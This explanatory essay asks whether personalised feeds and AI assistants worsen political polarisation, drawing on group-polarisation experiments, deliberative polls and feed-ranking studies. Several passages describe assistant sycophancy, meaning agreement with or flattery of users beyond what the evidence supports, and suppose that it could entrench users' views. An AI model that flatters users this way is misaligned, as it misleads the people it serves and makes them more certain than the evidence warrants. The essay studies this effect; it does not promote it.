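# Do personalised feeds and AI assistants make group polarisation worse?

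## Polarisation, echo chambers and personalised systems

Group polarisation is the tendency of groups to end a discussion with a more extreme version of the view their members already leaned towards. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1960s, mostly in small groups talking face to face. People now get a good deal of their political information from software that adapts to each user, including personalised feeds on platforms such as Facebook and X, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Many critics suspect that both give users the same steady agreement as a like-minded group would, and that opinions harden as a result.

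Whether the critics are right depends on which kind of polarisation and which system they mean. People's opinions can become more extreme without the main parties moving further apart. People can also come to loathe the other party while disagreeing with it less. A feed mostly picks from what other people have posted, while an assistant writes its own reply, so the two affect readers quite differently. We would therefore learn little about assistants from evidence that feeds do little harm.

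### Four meanings of polarisation

*Understanding Polarization*, by Bramson, Grim and colleagues, distinguishes nine phenomena called polarisation and suggests a measure for each. The debate over feeds and assistants mainly concerns four measures, which do not correspond neatly to those nine.

The legal scholar Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, stressed that group polarisation concerns movement inside one discussing group, and that "extreme" means extreme relative to where that group began. On a scale from zero to eight, according to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, a group whose median member starts at six will usually reach a judgement of seven after discussion, and a group whose median member starts at three will usually reach two. Two groups that start on opposite sides and talk only among themselves will therefore drift apart, but group polarisation can also occur without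 this drift when everyone leans the same way.

Attitude extremity is how far a person's opinion lies from the midpoint of the scale. It doesn't require a group or a discussion, so researchers can measure it in someone who has only ever talked to a chatbot.

Political scientists disagree about how much the partisan gap, the difference between the average opinions of two political camps, has grown among ordinary Americans. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes both sides. One side points out that the average distance between non-activist Democrats and Republicans on a liberal-conservative scale nearly doubled between 1972 and 2004. The other replies that the median citizen is still a centrist on most issues. Both can be right, since the two party averages can move apart while the median stays the same.

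Affective polarisation is dislike of the other political camp compared with liking for one's own. The usual measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The score is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other. In the main American election survey, the average score rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, as Iyengar and colleagues report, because people cooled towards the other party, not because they warmed to their own. Other surveys ask about social distance, such as whether respondents would be upset if their child married someone from the other party. In 1960, 4 or 5 percent said yes, and by 2010 a third of Democrats and half of Republicans did. But opposition falls sharply when respondents learn that the future in-law is largely apolitical, so the question partly measures a dislike of political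 talk.

These figures are for the United States. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) estimates both issue-based and affective polarisation for 92 countries over 49 years.

An invented survey shows how the measures can give different results. Five colleagues rate their support for banning cars from their city centre on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for). Three vote for Party A and two for Party B. They discuss the plan over lunch, then rate their support again.

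| | Party | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | A | 7 | 8 |
| Bilal | A | 8 | 9 |
| Carla | A | 9 | 10 |
| Dev | B | 6 | 7 |
| Edith | B | 6 | 7 |
| Group average | | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Average distance from midpoint | | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Gap between party averages | | 2 | 2 |

The group leaned towards a ban and now leans further, which is group polarisation. Attitude extremity has risen by one point. The partisan gap has not changed, because voters of both parties moved equally far towards a ban. Nobody measured affective polarisation, but it may well have fallen, since the group had a friendly lunch together.

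The partisan gap can also grow without answers becoming more extreme. Suppose the three Party A voters had started at 7, 7 and 3 and the two Party B voters at 3 and 7, and that after an election campaign all the A voters answered 7 and both B voters answered 3. Every answer is still two points from the midpoint and the group average is still 5.4, but the partisan gap has grown from about 0.7 to 4. Someone who reads that a feed "increases polarisation" needs to know which of these measures the researchers used.

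### Missing voices and distrusted voices

The usual explanation is that personalised systems might polarise people by trapping them in "bubbles" or "echo chambers". The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that these are different problems, though most writers treat the terms as synonyms.

An epistemic bubble is an information supply that leaves out relevant voices, whether or not anyone intended to exclude them. Nguyen imagines someone whose whole social network consists of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. This person will hear all about new developments in opera and ballet, but may miss what is happening in rap, or that the country is sliding into fascism, even though every source is trustworthy. The writer Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for the effects of personalised search results and feeds. Filter bubbles are one kind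 of epistemic bubble, but people also build epistemic bubbles without any technology, by moving to neighbourhoods full of people like themselves.

Bubbles also make people overconfident. Agreement from others is normally a reason to be surer of a belief, but much less so if one chose those people because they agreed. In Nguyen's example, someone who assembles a circle of friends who believe in the Paleo diet should not be impressed that they all recommend it. Likewise, when an assistant endorses a view because the user has just expressed it, its agreement is not independent evidence for that view.

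An echo chamber is a community whose members have learned to distrust outside voices. Members must share some core beliefs, including reasons to think outsiders dishonest, malicious or unreliable. Nguyen builds on a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose constant attacks on the "mainstream media" left followers dependent on a small set of approved sources. Members may hear the other side every day with little effect. According to Nguyen, exposure to contrary evidence can burst a bubble but may even reinforce an echo chamber.

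A community can both limit its members' exposure to counter-evidence and lead them to dismiss it, and the results look alike from the outside. Belief insulation is a useful term for the state of a belief that is rarely exposed to counter-evidence, or not moved by it, whatever the cause. Because the term describes a belief rather than a community, it also applies to one person using an assistant alone. An insulated belief can be moderate, and it can also be true.

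A feed could produce a bubble, since ranking some posts high pushes others out of sight. It is less obvious how ranking could lead people to distrust the other side, unless the posts it favours attack that side's honesty.

### What feeds and assistants are

A personalised feed is a stream of posts, videos or news items that a platform selects and orders separately for each user. The software learns from behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. As Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, platforms rank largely by engagement, putting the items that the software predicts will draw the most of these responses at the top.

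A conversational assistant is a program that answers questions and requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, software that has learned to generate text from enormous amounts of existing text. Everything the user has written in a conversation shapes the next reply, including any hint of what the user believes, and assistants with a memory feature also draw on details from earlier conversations. This adaptation can take the form of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports.

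A personalised feed involves something like a group, because its users mostly read other people's posts and see the likes and replies attached. A private chat with an assistant involves only one person, so it cannot cause group polarisation in Sunstein's sense, although the assistant might supply the same lopsided set of arguments that a like-minded group would. Researchers who study assistants can instead ask whether people who start on opposite sides end up closer together (convergence) or further apart (divergence) than they would have without the system.

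Personalised feeds and AI assistants both have very large audiences. Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). That figure covers the messaging services WhatsApp and Messenger as well as Facebook and Instagram, so the number of people who scroll a Meta feed each day is presumably lower. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Most of that use has little to do with politics. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that only 10 percent of people worldwide get news from AI chatbots in a given week, up from 7 percent (The Decoder, *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*).

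### How to read the experiments

If heavy users of a political feed hold extreme views, the feed may have made them extreme, or they may have sought it out because they already were. A randomised experiment can separate these explanations, which a one-time survey cannot, because it assigns people to different versions of the system by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so any later difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the system.

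Stray and colleagues did this on real platforms with 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. They had participants install a browser extension and randomly assigned each person either to the platforms' ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives, such as one that moved up posts showing curiosity or compassion. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied the use of assistants by 1,500 participants across thirty kinds of decision, from investing money to supporting a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to chat with an ordinary assistant, to chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or not to chat at all.

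The comparison group determines what such an experiment can show. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants never chatted with an assistant, so they can estimate the effect of using one compared with not using one. If they had only compared a very sycophantic assistant with a mildly sycophantic one, they could have learned that sycophancy matters, but not whether using an assistant leaves people further apart. Stray and colleagues compared new feed rankings with the existing one and had no group without feeds, so their result covers only the effect of changing the ranking.

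Feed experiments are also limited because they change the feeds of only a few thousand people. Their friends' feeds stay the same, and the people who write the posts still try to attract the same clicks. Stray and colleagues expect a change across a whole platform to have a larger effect for this reason, and also because their extension could not change feeds on phones. That prediction is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

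Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. When answers form a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one SD of the average. Reporting effects in SDs lets readers compare questions that use different scales. For example, on a scale from 0 to 100 where the SD is 25 points, an effect of 0.03 SD is less than one point and an effect of 0.22 SD is five and a half points.

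In the main results of the two experiments, the alternative rankings lowered an index of affective polarisation, built from thermometer and social-distance questions, by about 0.03 SD, and chatting with the ordinary assistant brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 SD closer together. These effects are not directly comparable, so the sevenfold difference does not mean that assistants are seven times as powerful as feeds. The first is a change in dislike of a party after months of using a re-ranked feed. The second is a change in the gap between two groups' decisions minutes after a chat, so if both groups moved equally, each moved by only 0.11 SD.

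The new rankings in the feed experiment narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one by about 1.5 thermometer degrees. Someone who rated their own party at 75 and the other at 35 would go from a gap of 40 degrees to 38.5, a change too small to notice in conversation. But Stray and colleagues put the average rise in the American gap over recent decades at 0.6 degrees a year, so the new rankings undid the equivalent of two and a half years of it. Both descriptions are accurate, and people on different sides of the debate tend to cite different ones.

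A null result means that researchers found no difference they could distinguish from chance. There may be no effect, or the effect may be smaller than the experiment could detect.

### The main positions

Some argue that personalised feeds make polarisation worse because ranking by engagement favours posts that are sensational, hostile or flattering to a reader's political identity. Others argue that feeds have little effect, and can point to large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which researchers restored chronological order, or showed people less content from like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarisation.

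The disagreement about assistants is newer. Many researchers expect agreeable assistants to strengthen users' existing beliefs. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts to predict the outcome of their experiment, 82.3 percent thought that chatting with an assistant would push people with opposite leanings further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann now argue that assistants bring users closer together, because even a flattering assistant gives users information they lacked.

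Finally, some researchers think the effect on polarisation depends on how a system is designed. Stray and colleagues take this view of feeds, and argue that a platform can favour bridging content, which people on both sides of a divide value, without necessarily losing its users' attention. On this view, asking what feeds or assistants do in general makes little sense, because the answer may change when a company changes what its system optimises for.

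## Why discussion among like-minded people makes their views more extreme

Psychologists came across group polarisation while studying risk. Stoner (1961), in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave management students a series of invented dilemmas. In one, an engineer must choose between a secure job with a modest salary and a better-paid job at a new company that may fail. The students named the lowest odds of the new company succeeding at which they would advise him to move. They answered alone first, then discussed each dilemma in a group and agreed on a joint answer. The groups tended to accept worse odds than their members had accepted alone.

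Psychologists called this the "risky shift". It surprised them, because groups had seemed to pull people towards the middle. In the 1930s Muzafer Sherif had people say aloud how far a point of light appeared to move, and their estimates drifted towards a middle value. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, attributes the difference to discussion, since Sherif's participants never had to reach an agreement by talking.

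The shift towards risk was only one example of this effect. On dilemmas where most people leaned towards caution, discussion tended to make groups more cautious, though the evidence for this was weaker. *Group-Induced Extremization*, an early review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, reports a 1971 British experiment that used a seven-point scale on which low numbers meant more risk. Discussion moved the average from 2.42 to 1.67 where people leaned towards risk, but only from 5.27 to 5.45 where they leaned towards caution, a change too small to rule out chance.

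Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969) then found the same pattern in political attitudes. Their participants were 140 male secondary school students in France, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. The students rated statements about President de Gaulle or about Americans on a scale from −3 to +3, discussed them in small groups until they agreed on a rating, and then rated them again alone. Their mildly favourable opinion of de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, and their mildly unfavourable opinion of Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. These shifts are small, but the students kept to the more extreme view when they answered alone, so they had not simply given way to end the discussion.

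David Myers and George Bishop (1970) put people into discussion groups with others who had similar levels of racial prejudice, without requiring them to agree. On a scale from −9 to +9, where lower scores meant more prejudice, the more prejudiced groups moved from −1.10 to −3.01 and the less prejudiced ones from 2.94 to 3.41. The gap between them grew from about 4 points to 6.4. People who answered twice without the discussion did not shift.

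These figures are group averages, and a group's average can become more extreme while its members become more moderate. Lamm and colleagues illustrate this with four people who stand at +5, +2, +1 and −2. If the lone opponent moves to 0 and nobody else moves, the group average rises from 1.5 to 2, but the members' average distance from the midpoint falls from 2.5 to 2. They suspected that much of the early evidence reflected a minority giving way to a majority in this way. They did not think this explained all of it, because one experiment had found that individual members also became more extreme. This distinction matters for assistants because someone chatting alone with one has no majority to give way to.

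### Arguments, comparison and identity

The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur attributed the effect to persuasive arguments. They proposed that people base an opinion on the arguments they know, and that in discussion they learn the arguments others know. If the group leans one way, most of the arguments they learn will favour that side.

Suppose three friends are discussing a proposal for a tram line. Each knows two arguments for it that the others don't, and all three know the same argument against it, which is the cost. Each therefore starts with two arguments in favour and one against. After they share everything they know, each has six in favour and one against. If they weigh every argument equally, each now has reason to support the tram more strongly than before. Nobody pressured anyone, and nobody reasoned badly, except perhaps by forgetting that a group of supporters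 is likely to know few of the arguments against the tram.

The theory also predicts that nobody would have moved if all three friends had known the same two arguments in favour, because sharing them would have left the balance at 2 to 1. It further predicts that the friends will become less extreme if three opponents join the conversation. Suppose each opponent knows two arguments against the tram that nobody else knows, and all three know the same argument in favour, which is new to the supporters. After everyone has shared, all six people know seven arguments on each side.

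Social comparison is a rival explanation. People like to think that they hold the opinion their group admires at least as firmly as those around them. Someone who considers herself a keen supporter of trams may find that she is only average among other supporters, and become keener so that she stands out again. This can happen even if she learns the others' positions without hearing their reasons.

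Both explanations predict the same shift in a like-minded group, so Vinokur and Burnstein put 455 undergraduates into groups that contained two opposed camps of similar size. They reasoned that the camps should move further apart if social comparison drove the effect, and closer together if arguments drove it, because each camp would hear arguments it had not heard before. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports that the camps moved a long way towards each other. The overall group average also became more extreme, as usual, but by much less. The camps converged less on popular topics, which is expected if the students had already heard most of the arguments.

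This is strong evidence that arguments matter, but weaker evidence that comparison doesn't. Students in a mixed group may compare themselves with everyone in the room rather than with their own camp, which would also pull the camps together. Burnstein and Vinokur had already argued in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that persuasive arguments alone could explain the shift. They were replying to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who thought that comparison gives people the motive to shift and that arguments make shifting easier. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found support for both processes, though arguments tended to have larger effects.

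Arguments can also push a group in a direction that its starting position would not predict. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) asked over 3,000 citizens in more than 500 mock juries to decide how severely to punish a defendant. When jurors used a rating scale, deliberation made high ratings higher and low ratings lower, which is ordinary group polarisation. When they set awards in dollars, the jury's figure was systematically higher than the median juror had wanted before deliberation. The researchers suggest that arguments for a larger award are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one.

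John Turner and his colleagues offered a third explanation, group identity. They argued that people who identify with a group try to work out what its members typically believe, and then adopt that belief. What seems typical depends on who the outsiders are. If a group's members stand at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10 and the outsiders stand around 2, the member at 8 will seem more representative than the one at 6, because she differs most clearly from the outsiders. The group's views therefore shift upwards. If the outsiders stood at 10 instead, the group's views should shift downwards.

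Michael Hogg, Turner and Barbara Davidson (1990) tested this with risk dilemmas. People who compared their group with a more cautious one thought their group's position was riskier than it had been, and people who compared their group with a riskier one thought its position was more cautious. Neither of the other theories obviously predicts this. In an earlier experiment, Diane Mackie and Joel Cooper (1984) had students listen to a taped discussion, and the students moved further towards the speakers' view if they believed the speakers belonged to their own group. The students heard the same arguments in both cases, so arguments can't explain the difference. Arguments may still explain most of the shift in ordinary discussions, where nobody has drawn attention to a rival group.

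Stating a view repeatedly may also make it more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member talked about an issue and heard others discuss it. Members who expressed their view repeatedly became more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated and used each other's arguments. A theory that relies on new arguments does not easily explain the effect of repeating one's own view, because people already know what they think.

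The sociologist Noah Friedkin objected to explaining shifts only by features of the whole group, such as its stock of arguments. His *Choice Shift and Group Polarization* argues that shifts arise wherever some members have more influence than others. For example, three people at 6, 6 and 9 on a scale where higher numbers are more extreme have an average of 7. If the person at 9 has twice the influence of each of the others, they will settle on 7.5. If one of the people at 6 has twice the influence instead, they will settle on 6.75 and become slightly more moderate. Unequal influence therefore explains why groups shift, but it explains a regular shift towards the extreme only if people with extreme views also tend to have more influence.

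### Like-minded groups in Colorado

Most of these experiments used students, and many of the topics mattered little to them. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 Colorado citizens to discuss issues that divided the country: global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met in small groups with each other, and so did participants from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one.

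The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the two sides moved further apart. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) also reports that opinions within each camp became more alike, and that even anonymous opinions became more extreme. Participants' private views had therefore changed too, although a wish to fit in can affect what people privately believe.

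The experiment was small, with 63 people from two cities, and nobody checked whether they still held the more extreme views months later. A more serious limit is that it had no mixed groups and no groups that answered the questions twice without talking, so it can't show how much of the shift came from being among like-minded people and how much from talking about politics at all.

### Mixed groups in Dallas

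A much larger event in 2019 had the opposite result. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, spends a few days discussing the issues under controlled conditions, and then answers the survey again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such poll, "America in One Room", which brought 526 registered voters from around the United States to Dallas for a long weekend. A comparison group of 844 stayed home and answered essentially the same questions.

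The organisers assigned participants at random to groups of about 13, so Democrats and Republicans sat together. Advisers with opposing views had vetted the briefing materials, which gave the strongest arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. Moderators tried to cover the arguments on both sides and did not share their own opinions. Each group also agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with each other. Nobody voted, and participants gave their final opinions only in a confidential questionnaire.

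Fishkin and colleagues focus on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. A proposal qualified if at least 15 percent of one party chose one end of a 0-to-10 scale, at least 15 percent of the other party chose the opposite end, and most of each party's remaining members were on the same side as its extremes. After the weekend, the two party averages were closer on 22 of the 26. The change was statistically significant in 19 cases, including one in which the gap barely narrowed but both parties ended up on the same side. The paper's figures imply that the average gap across all 26 proposals fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0.

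The parties did not generally meet in the middle. On most of the proposals both averages moved in the same direction, and one moved further:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
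| Expand oil and gas production | 3.90 → 3.21 | 7.00 → 6.47 | 3.07 → 3.26 |

On refugees, the gap between the parties shrank even though the Democrats' average moved further from the midpoint. Polite compromise would have moved the two sides towards each other, so the pattern looks more like a response to arguments.

Partisans who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of this was bound to happen, since someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards. But the change was still significant when Fishkin and colleagues compared it with the comparison group's, so the scale alone doesn't explain it.

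Affective polarisation also fell. Democrats' thermometer ratings of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6 degrees, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose from 20.2 to 34.6. The comparison group's ratings hardly changed. Relative to that group, the gap between own-party and other-party ratings shrank by about 10 degrees among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The re-ranked feeds that Stray and colleagues tested narrowed this gap by about 1.5 degrees.

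### Why the two results differ

Participants in Colorado talked to people who already agreed with them, while participants in Dallas talked to people from both parties. The Dallas event also lasted a whole weekend and had balanced briefings, trained moderators, experts with opposing views and a confidential questionnaire. Because the two events differed in so many ways, we can't tell which difference mattered by comparing them.

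Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information showed little or no change of opinion, so balanced reading material doesn't seem to be enough without discussion. Vinokur and Burnstein's students moved closer together in evenly split groups without a weekend of expert panels. Mixing the group may therefore account for much of this convergence by itself, at least on topics that people don't feel strongly about.

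Fishkin and colleagues argue that balanced arguments can move partisans because they arrive having heard mostly one side, so most of the arguments new to them come from the other. In the tram example, supporters in the mixed group hear both sides, but what they learn from the opponents shifts their balance of arguments from 2 to 1 to even. On this account, the same process produces polarisation in Colorado and convergence in Dallas, depending on which arguments people hadn't yet heard.

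The account is plausible, but the Dallas weekend would have weakened the other mechanisms too. There was no show of hands, so participants had less chance to compare themselves with their own side, and the moderators encouraged them to treat each other as equals with a shared task rather than as rival teams. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the warmer feelings between the parties more to this cooperative contact than to the arguments.

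The changes of opinion did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people again in July 2020, ten months later. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), participants' average position on immigration had moved from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but by July it had returned to 4.01. Relative to the comparison group, the long-term effects on policy opinions seemed to have disappeared, although differences in voting remained. Fishkin and colleagues point out that participants had gone home to their usual friends and media during a bitter election campaign. What participants heard every day may have outweighed the intense weekend, but ordinary forgetting would produce much the same figures.

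*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reanalysed data from American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, and again found that the partisan gap had narrowed, by an average of 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap did not narrow when other people discussed the same proposals with chatbots. The narrowing is smaller than on the 26 Dallas proposals, probably because Fishkin and colleagues chose those as the most divisive. Because the data come from old polls, the result supports the claim that the gap narrows but adds little evidence about the cause.

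Most of the laboratory evidence on like-minded groups comes from before the 1990s, when researchers rarely registered their predictions in advance, and many of the samples were small. The effect went in the same direction with many tasks and in several countries, so I trust its direction more than any particular estimate of its size.

### What a feed or an assistant would have to supply

Software can have the same effect on someone as a group discussion, without imitating one, if it supplies whatever in the discussion made people's views more extreme.

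If discussion makes views more extreme by exposing people to new arguments, a feed or assistant must give users reasons they haven't heard before, mostly on one side, to have the same effect. A feed that favours like-minded posts could do this, as Sunstein has long feared of online media, although the tenth post making the same point should add little. An assistant could do it in a single reply. One of the three friends could ask it for more reasons to support the tram and receive the other four arguments without meeting the other two friends. The assistant could just as easily supply the opponents' arguments, and whether it does may depend on how the user phrases the question.

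Social comparison requires other people, or at least information about their views. Likes and replies on a feed show users where others stand and which opinions those people admire. An assistant can express approval too, but users may not feel they have to keep up with it. Its praise might make them more confident without giving them a reason to outdo others.

Group identity requires users to think in terms of "us" and "them". A feed could encourage this by showing them the most obnoxious posts from the other camp. To do the same, an assistant would probably have to remind users which camp they belong to, or seem to belong to it itself.

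An assistant seems more likely than a feed to make people's views more extreme through repetition. People mostly read when they scroll through a feed, but chatting with an assistant requires them to put their opinion into words, often several times in one conversation. A sycophantic assistant may then repeat that opinion and build on it, much as members of the more polarised groups in Brauer and colleagues' study did with each other's opinions.

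## The case that personalised feeds make polarisation worse

Critics of personalised feeds make three claims that are easily confused. Some say that feeds narrow exposure, so users rarely see opposing views. Others say that feeds amplify hostility, so users see more contempt between political camps than they otherwise would. A third group says that feeds learn from the behaviour they cause, so any harm they do grows with use. Evidence for one claim can be evidence against another. For example, a feed full of insults from political opponents would amplify hostility without narrowing exposure.

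### Choosing the news and having software choose it

The worry about narrowing predates personalised feeds. In 1999 Sunstein wrote about internet discussion groups, whose members are often anonymous and often think of themselves as a group. Both conditions strengthen group polarisation, so he expected these groups to polarise more than groups that met in person. He cited an experiment in which groups of three chose among three job applicants, with each member holding only part of the information. The researchers had written the résumés so that one applicant fitted the job best, but almost no group picked that applicant. Members mentioned the good points of the emerging favourite and withheld the bad ones, and this bias was twice as large in groups that worked online. Sunstein acknowledged that the task had nothing to do with politics.

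In *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, an excerpt from the 2001 book *Republic.com*, Sunstein argued that people can polarise without talking to each other. If conservatives visit conservative websites and environmentalists visit environmentalist ones, each group will meet a lopsided set of arguments and learn where like-minded people stand. General-interest newspapers and broadcasters had countered this by showing people topics and opinions they had not asked for. Sunstein did not claim that most people would cut themselves off from opposing views, but he thought it bad enough if some did, since the people keenest to filter out those views are usually the ones who most need to hear them.

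He also saw benefits in like-minded groups, and his concern was with lasting insulation from other views. The antislavery and civil rights movements were extreme in their time, and discussion among supporters helped them grow. People with low status often say little in mixed groups and may need a group of their own to work out what they think.

In *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization* (2007), Sunstein recalled a 1995 prediction by the technologist Nicholas Negroponte that everyone would one day design a personal newspaper, the "Daily Me". Sunstein observed that readers no longer had to design it, because a website could work out what they would like from the habits of similar people. To explain polarisation, he added that people who are unsure what they think tend to stay near the middle, and that when others confirm a tentative view, they become more confident and therefore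 more extreme.

In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, Eli Pariser argued that personalised services pose a different problem from partisan news. Someone who turns on Fox News has chosen it and knows which way it leans. Pariser thought that users of personalised services, who have not chosen the filter and can't see how it works, may mistake its output for a neutral picture of the world. One of his friends got an unusual number of investment stories when she looked up the oil company BP, and never found out why. He added that each user is alone in the bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers.

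This last point fits badly with Sunstein's account, which relies partly on social comparison, and it leaves out the comments and likes that users see on a feed. Sunstein and Pariser also blame different causes. If Sunstein is right about self-sorting, one-sided feeds mostly reflect what people chose to follow, and an unranked feed would be one-sided too. Pariser's argument holds only if the software makes feeds more one-sided than those choices alone would.

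### How engagement ranking works

Personalised feeds usually rank posts by the actions a user is likely to take, without reference to politics. For each post it could show, the software estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions, such as liking the post or replying to it. It multiplies each probability by a weight that reflects how much the company values that action, adds up the results to get a score, and sorts the posts from the highest score to the lowest. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of action, including retweeting, replying, and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

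Suppose a company's software gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, and it is ranking two posts about a new cycle lane. One post calmly explains the plan, and the other calls everyone who supports it an idiot.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 0.10 | 0.01 | (0.10 × 1) + (0.01 × 10) = 0.20 |
| Hostile post | 0.06 | 0.05 | (0.06 × 1) + (0.05 × 10) = 0.56 |

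The user is more likely to like the calm post, but the hostile post scores almost three times as high and goes to the top. Without the weights, the posts would tie, since each post's probabilities add up to 0.11. The hostile post ranks higher because the company gives replies more weight than likes, and gives furious replies the same weight as grateful ones.

Ranking posts by engagement can narrow a feed or widen it. People who like posts from their own side and scroll past everything else will see more of their own side, while those who can't resist arguing will see more of the other side, probably including the people who irritate them most. Engagement ranking is therefore a fairly clear reason to expect more hostility, but there is no clear reason to expect it to isolate people.

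### Opposing news on Facebook

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) tested whether Facebook narrows exposure to news and whether that matters. In February and March 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users filled in a survey. Near the end of the survey, Levy offered a random third of them subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC and the *New York Times*. Another third were offered conservative outlets, such as Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, and the rest got no offer. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. Facebook's software then selected which of the outlets' posts to show them, and they chose what to read. About two months later, 17,635 of the original participants answered a second survey.

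People were quite willing to read the other side's news. Among participants who let a browser extension record what they saw, offering them opposing news outlets raised visits to those outlets' websites by 79 percent over two weeks, though only from 1.7 visits to about 3.

Participants offered opposing outlets also ended up slightly less hostile towards the other party than those offered like-minded ones, scoring 0.03 SD lower on an index of affective polarisation. The gap between their thermometer ratings of the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller. These averages include people who ignored the offer. For those who subscribed because of it, Levy estimates effects of 0.06 SD and 0.96 degrees. The thermometer result on its own is statistically weak. More than half of the original participants never took the second survey, although the two groups that got an offer dropped out at similar rates.

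Political opinions did not detectably change. Levy can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any effect larger than 0.8 percent of the difference between liberals and conservatives. This fits poorly with Sunstein's argument, which predicts that people will hold more extreme opinions when the arguments they hear come mostly from one side. Two months of headlines may have been too little exposure to change opinions, since posts from leading news outlets made up only about a tenth of an ordinary participant's feed. The largest change on the index was in how hard people found it to see things from each party's point of view. Levy suggests that participants came to understand why the other party takes the positions it does, without finding its reasons very important.

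The evidence that Facebook filtered the news comes from counting posts. In the two weeks after the offer, participants offered like-minded outlets saw 64 extra posts from them, while those offered opposing outlets saw 31. The second group had accepted fewer of the outlets, and they seem to have used Facebook a little less afterwards. Levy calculated how many more opposing posts they would have seen if just one of these factors had been equal, or if the software had given each opposing outlet the same share of the feed as a like-minded one. Equalising the software's share made the largest difference. The American Economic Association's *The Facebook filter bubble* (2021) contrasts this with cable television, where companies don't cut Fox News programmes for liberals who also watch MSNBC.

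So Pariser was right that the software can filter out sources that users have asked for. But Levy thinks Facebook ranks posts by past clicks, friends' behaviour and other signals that correlate with politics, rather than by whether the posts match a user's beliefs. Among participants who received no offer, the posts in the feed were no more like-minded than the outlets they had subscribed to. Levy also calculated an index of how much liberals and conservatives visit different news sites. It was 0.14 for visits that did not come through Facebook, 0.18 for visits through friends' posts and 0.43 for visits through pages that users subscribed to. Much of the separation on Facebook therefore seems to come from self-sorting, as Sunstein feared, although the software may have influenced which pages people came across.

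Levy also roughly estimated that if people saw equal amounts of news from both sides on Facebook, the gap between their ratings of the parties would shrink by 3.94 degrees. If their Facebook news were only as mixed as the news they read elsewhere online, the gap would shrink by 0.24 to 0.62 degrees. The smaller figures are the better guide to whether Facebook makes polarisation worse, because hardly anyone reads perfectly balanced news anywhere. They suggest that narrower news on Facebook contributes only a little to affective polarisation.

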